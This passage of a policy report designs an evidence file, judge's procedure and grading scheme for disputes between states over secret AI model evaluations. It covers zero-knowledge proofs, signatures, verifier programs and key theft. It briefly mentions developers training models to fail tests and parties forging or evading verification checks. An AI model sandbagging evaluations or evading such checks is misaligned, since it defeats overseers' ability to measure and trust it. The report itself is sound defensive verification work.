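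A proof of a badly chosen statement can also mislead a court. Bamberger and colleagues note that the parties must specify the statement beforehand and reduce it to exact operations on data. This is easy for "the lists share 300 records" but hard for "the programs are similar". Their example is DNA-analysis software in New York that a regulator had approved without specifying which changes would require a new approval. Employees apparently decided this themselves. Using a zero-knowledge proof would have required the regulator to define what it had approved.

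This precision makes mistakes harder to correct, because a flawed test stays in force after the parties have committed to it. Bamberger and colleagues suggest letting the parties revisit their commitments if something unexpected happens. Rivals would need to set strict limits on when this is allowed, since a party that is losing a dispute would have a reason to claim that something unexpected had happened.

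The proof also has to concern the right data. If a party runs it on a false file, the result is meaningless, and only other evidence can connect the commitment to the real object. Bamberger and colleagues mention published hashes, contracts, outside auditors and court orders as ways to establish that connection. For an AI model, that means tracking W from the commitment to the run, much as the OPCW tracks a sample.

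Zero-knowledge proofs also remove the chance that someone reading a whole document will notice a fact nobody thought to ask about. With Serbia's redacted records, for example, a program could check whether a blacked-out passage contained a particular name, but it couldn't settle whether the passage showed that Belgrade had directed a massacre. The method is far better suited to checking a count of correct answers than to interpreting the minutes of a meeting.

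Courts have little guidance so far on zero-knowledge proofs. The LexTech Institute noted in 2025 that such proofs about AI models would have to be admissible as evidence, and that standards for a valid proof still had to be developed. There seems to be no reported ruling on one. The rules for signatures and hashes are clearer. US federal rules let a qualified person certify that copied data are authentic, typically by comparing hashes. EU law forbids courts to reject an electronic signature merely because it is electronic. The EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity recommends zero-knowledge proofs for protecting privacy, but it has no rule on how a court should weigh one. For now, a party with a choice should rely on a signed contradiction before a zero-knowledge proof.

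*Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a working prototype for criminal cases that rely on secret police software, and considers how its existence might affect cases that don't use it. A judge could ask a party that pleads secrecy why it didn't offer a zero-knowledge proof instead, a question the UK didn't face when it pleaded naval secrecy in 1949.

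## An evidence file for an international adjudicator of AI evaluations

No international body rules on disputes over AI evaluations, and governments have shown little interest in creating one. In September 2026, G20 members backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, as TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported. China and Russia were among the supporters, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

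Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for a proposed "Manchester Compact". One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks of their models. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The announcement doesn't cover what happens when an expert and a developer disagree about a result.

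### What researchers have proposed

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre in a neutral country that both sides inspect and guard. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Programs would test the secret models there, and human assessors could step in when no program could settle a challenge. An assessor would look at agreed parts of the data and report each judgement as a single bit, compliant or not. Because assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to agree not to work for any state or major AI company for several years. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution should run any of this.

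An assessor could help when a developer complains that an evaluator's secret tests go beyond the agreed topic, a complaint that cryptography handles badly. Harack and colleagues worry that an evaluator could use such tests to spy, for example by checking whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The developer can't prove its complaint because it can't see the test items. An assessor from a neutral state could read them and report whether they go beyond the topic.

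Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system in which devices on the developer's network send the other side hashes of the traffic. The other side can later challenge a random sample. The developer then feeds the original data into a sealed environment, where each side's own computer repeats the work, and a result comes out only if the two computers agree. The check can fail in three ways:

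- The developer can't produce data that match the hash, so it has failed the challenge.
- The repeated computation gives a different output. The developer may have lied, or the equipment may have malfunctioned.
- The two computers disagree, and no result comes out.

The last two call for an investigation, which Cankaya doesn't cover because it is partly a political question. But he argues that the parties need an agreed procedure for deciding whether technical error or malice is to blame. Without one, a cheater can pass off violations as malfunctions, and a government that treats every bug as a violation will soon wreck the agreement.

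*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes checks on evaluation results in a larger scheme with six layers of evidence. Three are technical, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. The paper also notes that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself.

None of these proposals specifies what an accuser should give a judge. This report combines the techniques described so far into the file format, procedure and grades below, which no government or standards body has adopted. Ideas from a published proposal appear under its authors' names.

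### The fields of the file

The right-hand column shows what the developer would submit if the evaluator had sent 740 queries instead of 500.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty rule | The clause at issue and the signed agreement it comes from | Clause 4: one query per item, 500 in all |
| Registered keys | Each signer's public key and its registry entry | The evaluator's key for run 17 |
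| Protocol version | The hash of the document that defines the steps, message formats and model settings | Version 2.1 |
| Commitments | The values for the weights, items and answer key, signed by both parties | All three, dated before the run |
| Time stamps | Evidence that each commitment and message existed by a certain time | Query 501: 14 September, 15:40 |
| Signed messages | Only the disputed ones, with Merkle proofs where needed | Query 501 |
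| Proof, certificate or report | Any evidence beyond the signed messages | None needed |
| Verifier program | The hash of its source code, with instructions for compiling it | The signature checker |
| Plain-language statement | Exactly what the evidence proves, and the main thing it doesn't | "The evaluator signed a query numbered 501 in run 17, where the limit was 500. This does not show why." |

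The accuser signs the whole file. The parties should agree on the wording of the last field before the run, with one template for each kind of accusation. Otherwise, an accuser could attach a sound proof to an exaggerated claim, such as "The evaluator tried to steal the model."

The file should contain no encrypted secrets. Harack and colleagues mention the risk that someone will save encrypted data now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. A commitment made with a hash function and a long random number is safer to publish, because it is far shorter than a typical test item and doesn't contain the item in encrypted form.

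### Standards that could carry the fields

Several of these fields already have standards, written for other purposes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, publishes most of them as numbered documents called RFCs.

For zero-knowledge proofs, the nearest equivalent is ISO/IEC 27565, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (February 2026). It gives guidelines for using such proofs to reduce the personal data that organisations and users share, but it doesn't cover treaty evidence.

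An April 2025 draft of the same document, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), recommends that a proof include a fresh challenge or the date, and that it name the verifier. The first prevents someone from presenting the proof twice to the same verifier, and the second from presenting it to a different one. An evidence file needs the date and the run identifier, but naming one verifier would stop other governments from relying on it.

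| Field | Possible standard | Published | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered keys | X.509 certificates (RFC 5280) | 2008 | Who runs the registry |
| Time stamps | Time-Stamp Protocol (RFC 3161) | 2001 | Whose clock to trust |
| Signed messages | COSE (RFC 9052) | 2022 | The run, step and commitment fields |
| Attestation reports | Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711) | 2025 | Whether somebody has tampered with the machine |
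| Zero-knowledge proofs | ISO/IEC 27565 guidelines | 2026 | The file format and the statement to prove |

A time-stamping service receives a hash of a message, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the message itself. A dishonest operator could backdate a stamp, so rivals could use three services, one chosen by each side and one neutral, and accept a time only if at least two confirm it.

### The judge's procedure

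1. Check that the accuser has signed and completed the file, submitted it by the deadline and cited a rule that is in the agreement.
2. Look up every key and machine in the registry, and confirm that each was valid at the stamped time.
3. Check the signatures and Merkle proofs, and confirm that the commitments are older than the run.
4. If the file contains a proof, run two independently written verifier programs on it. If they disagree, suspend the case until the parties find the fault.
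5. Compare the result with the agreed wording and grade the evidence.
6. Send the file to the accused, which has 14 days to reply, for instance by opening some of its own commitments.
7. If the charge depends on the accused's secrets, order the proof that it promised in the agreement and set a deadline.
8. Rule that the breach is proved, that the accused failed to answer, that the charge is not proved or that the run is void.
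9. Publish the file and the ruling.

Any government can repeat the first five steps for itself, so the institution could be small. It would need a registry, access to time-stamping services and a panel that hears replies and sets deadlines. Governments that don't want a new AI regulator may find a small institution easier to accept.

The ruling covers what happened but not why. To separate errors from malice, Cankaya suggests testing the system beforehand to learn what typical false alarms look like. He also suggests limiting how many faults either side may cause, because someone can leak one bit by triggering a fault on purpose. The agreement could set a lighter penalty for a party that reports its own mistake before anyone accuses it.

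### Grading the evidence

| Grade | Evidence | Main weakness | Strongest ruling it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-contained certificates | A stolen key or a faulty verifier program | Breach proved |
| 2 | Proofs that need a response | Only the accused can produce them | Failed to answer |
| 3 | Attestation reports | Somebody may have tampered with the machine or stolen its key | Breach proved, under strict conditions |
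| 4 | Statistical findings and witnesses | Honest parties can fail a test, and witnesses can be wrong | A new run or a demand for proof |

Grade 1 includes signed contradictions, certificates from covert protocols and zero-knowledge accusations. A signed contradiction is the safest of these because the accused can read both messages. A zero-knowledge accusation should count as grade 1 only if both verifier programs accept it.

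An attestation report can prove a breach only if it comes from a registered machine that both sides guarded, and if both signed the report when the run ended. Otherwise, it belongs with the statistical findings.

Whistleblowers may provide the only direct evidence that a developer trained its model to fail tests. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A judge can't check testimony the way it can check a signature, but credible testimony is a good reason to order a new evaluation run.

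Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case together if they are independent. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheater has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another, and so a 1% chance of evading both. Two reports from the same machine are not independent, because whoever controls the machine can forge both.

### A true accusation

Suppose the evaluator really did send 740 queries. The developer files the evidence shown in the table of fields.

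The judge confirms that both parties signed the limit of 500 queries and that query 501 carries a valid signature under the evaluator's registered key. The query is also message 2,001 of the run, a position the protocol reserves for the score. The case needs no zero-knowledge proof, and the evidence gets grade 1.

The evaluator replies that its software crashed and resent some old queries. The judge can reject this explanation without reading any query, because a resent query keeps its old number and query 501 has a new one. The judge rules that the evaluator broke clause 4.

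The file doesn't prove that the evaluator was using the extra queries to copy the model. The developer may well believe it, but the ruling shouldn't mention it.

### An attempted framing

Suppose the evaluator stayed within the limit but dislikes the score of 388. It accuses the developer of tampering with the answers. According to its file, positions 58 and 391 contained the same item, but the developer signed different answers for them. In fact the items were different, and the developer honestly signed "B" for one and "D" for the other. The evaluator has found a bug that lets it prove a false statement about the items.

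The first three steps don't expose the fraud, because the keys, signatures and commitments are all genuine. In step 4, one verifier program accepts the proof, but the other, which a different team wrote, doesn't have the bug and rejects it. The judge suspends the case, the parties find the bug, and the charge fails.

If both programs had the bug, the false accusation would get grade 1. The developer could open its two answers, but this would only confirm that they differ, not test the claim about the items. The agreement could therefore let an accused developer demand that the evaluator reload its committed items into the shared environment, where a short program would compare items 58 and 391 and release one bit showing whether they match. Here the items differ, so the judge would dismiss the charge. The judge should also dismiss it if the evaluator refuses to reload the items.

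This second check depends on secure hardware rather than on the proof system, so a forger would have to defeat both. If the evaluator tried the cruder approach of forging an attestation report on its own server, the report would fail at step 2 because the server isn't registered.

The evaluator signed the file, so the judge can prove that the evaluator made a false accusation. A heavy automatic penalty would discourage honest evaluators from making accusations, because bugs in their software may also produce false ones. Making the evaluator pay for the extra check seems fairer for a first offence.

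### Who writes and audits the verifier program

Harack and colleagues point out that a person checking certain cryptographic proofs has to trust only their own computer and its ability to check them. This gives such proofs an advantage over most digital evidence, though it leaves open the question of who wrote the program.

FDD, a Washington research institute, studied this problem in a pilot on reporting software flaws. Three anonymous sets of real network scans represented three energy companies. VIA, a technology company, generated proofs of whether each network had any of 38 known flaws, and FDD received the answers without seeing the scans. FDD concluded that the US government should set five requirements before accepting such proofs as evidence of compliance. The right-hand column applies them to AI evaluations.

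| FDD's requirement | Equivalent in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| People with no stake in the outcome review the rules in the proof program | Neutral experts review each relation before the run |
| An outside standard defines what the proof must cover | The agreement requires the proof of a score to cover all 500 items |
| Approved tools sign the input data | The shared environment signs what the model actually answered |
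| Independent checks govern any one-time setup | The parties choose a proof system that needs no secret setup |
| NIST validates the proof system | The parties name the exact system they accept |

The fourth requirement matters most between rivals. Some proof systems start with a setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can undetectably forge any proof. Avoiding such systems is simpler than supervising the setup. NIST hasn't validated any zero-knowledge proof system in the way the fifth requirement demands, so for now the parties have to decide for themselves which one to trust.

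FDD also expects lawyers to advise companies against relying on these proofs until regulators clarify whether they count. States can settle the question by writing into their agreement that the judge will admit the proofs.

The two sides could write the specification together, then have separate teams write the two verifier programs in different programming languages. Harack and colleagues recommend building verification systems in the open, perhaps with rewards for finding bugs, while keeping the test content secret. Each side could also submit practice files, some with true accusations and some with false ones. If a program accepted a false accusation, the parties would have to fix the program before the run.

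Someone may find a bug in the program after a ruling, so the accuser should keep its private inputs for an agreed period, perhaps ten years, so that it can make a new proof for the corrected program. If it can't produce that proof, the judge should withdraw the ruling.

### A state that says its key was stolen

An accused state can claim that a thief signed the incriminating message. The judge has no good way to test this claim. Inspecting the state's security systems would be intrusive, and finding no trace of a thief would prove little.

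Under the rule suggested earlier, each party answers for its registered key until it reports a theft, so it bears the risk until then. The report affects only later messages, which the time stamps identify. Otherwise, a cheater could wait for an accusation and then disown the whole run.

This rule is hard on a state that doesn't notice its key has been stolen, especially as the thief may be the accuser. The parties can make theft harder by using a new key for each run, which the registry stops accepting when the run ends. They can also split each key among five offices so that any three can sign together. Requiring all five would be safer against thieves, but one office could then block the run. Harack and colleagues raise the same objection to hardware licences that need every keyholder's approval, since each keyholder can veto them.

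A public log would help the owner notice a theft. Suppose a signature counts only if its hash appears in the log within ten minutes. The owner watches the log for signatures it didn't make and has two days to disown them.

The log protects honest parties but lets some cheaters escape. An evaluator that privately signs "412" for its own government won't log the message, so the developer can't use it as evidence if it later leaks. The parties could exempt final scores from the logging rule, but someone with a stolen key could then forge a score without the key's owner noticing.

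A cheater could also disown a message it really signed. In the example, the evaluator could disown query 501 and keep the 240 extra answers. Disowning a message should therefore void the run, and doing so twice in five years should be a breach in itself. A dishonest state might still escape punishment once, but that seems acceptable in order to protect a state whose key was really stolen.

Two states can guard against false entries in the registry by exchanging long-term public keys in person and printing the keys' fingerprints in an annex to the agreement. Each state then uses its long-term key to sign its key for each run. If many states join, each can keep its own copy of the registry and compare it with the others.

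### Signatures that must hold for decades

In 2050, a government may want to rely on a ruling from 2026. If somebody has broken the signature scheme by then, anyone could forge a message that looks as if the evaluator signed it in 2026. Older schemes based on elliptic curves are vulnerable to large quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how NIST plans to replace them.

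One replacement, ML-DSA, depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that attacking ML-DSA this way needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the algorithm doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

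That is reassuring for signatures that have to last a few years, but less so for ones that have to last 25. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, although it isn't clear whether they will make it practical. The algorithm also shows that scaling up these schemes adds much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed, so larger keys alone may be a poor long-term defence. Other schemes may also have undiscovered weaknesses. In early December, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*).

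CIRG recommends using the highest available security level, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. For the evidence file, each party could sign every message with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that depends only on hash functions, so a forger would have to break both. At the highest security level, the two signatures together take up 34,419 bytes, so a run of 2,001 messages would need about 69 megabytes, which is little storage for an important evaluation.

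Time stamps also protect old signatures. If a trusted record shows that a signature existed in 2026, a method of forgery discovered in 2045 doesn't cast doubt on it. But time-stamping services also use signatures, so somebody has to stamp the whole file again with a newer scheme before the old one fails. The IETF's Evidence Record Syntax (RFC 4998), published in 2007, defines a format for this. The adjudicator could renew the stamps every five years and let each party keep a copy.

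The parties can't choose the signature scheme inside a processor. Intel's TDX reports have used an elliptic-curve signature, which a quantum computer could eventually forge, so both parties have another reason to sign each report themselves with the two schemes above. Some zero-knowledge proofs also depend on elliptic curves and need the same care. A judge in 2050 should accept such a proof only if its time stamps show that it existed before anyone could have forged it.
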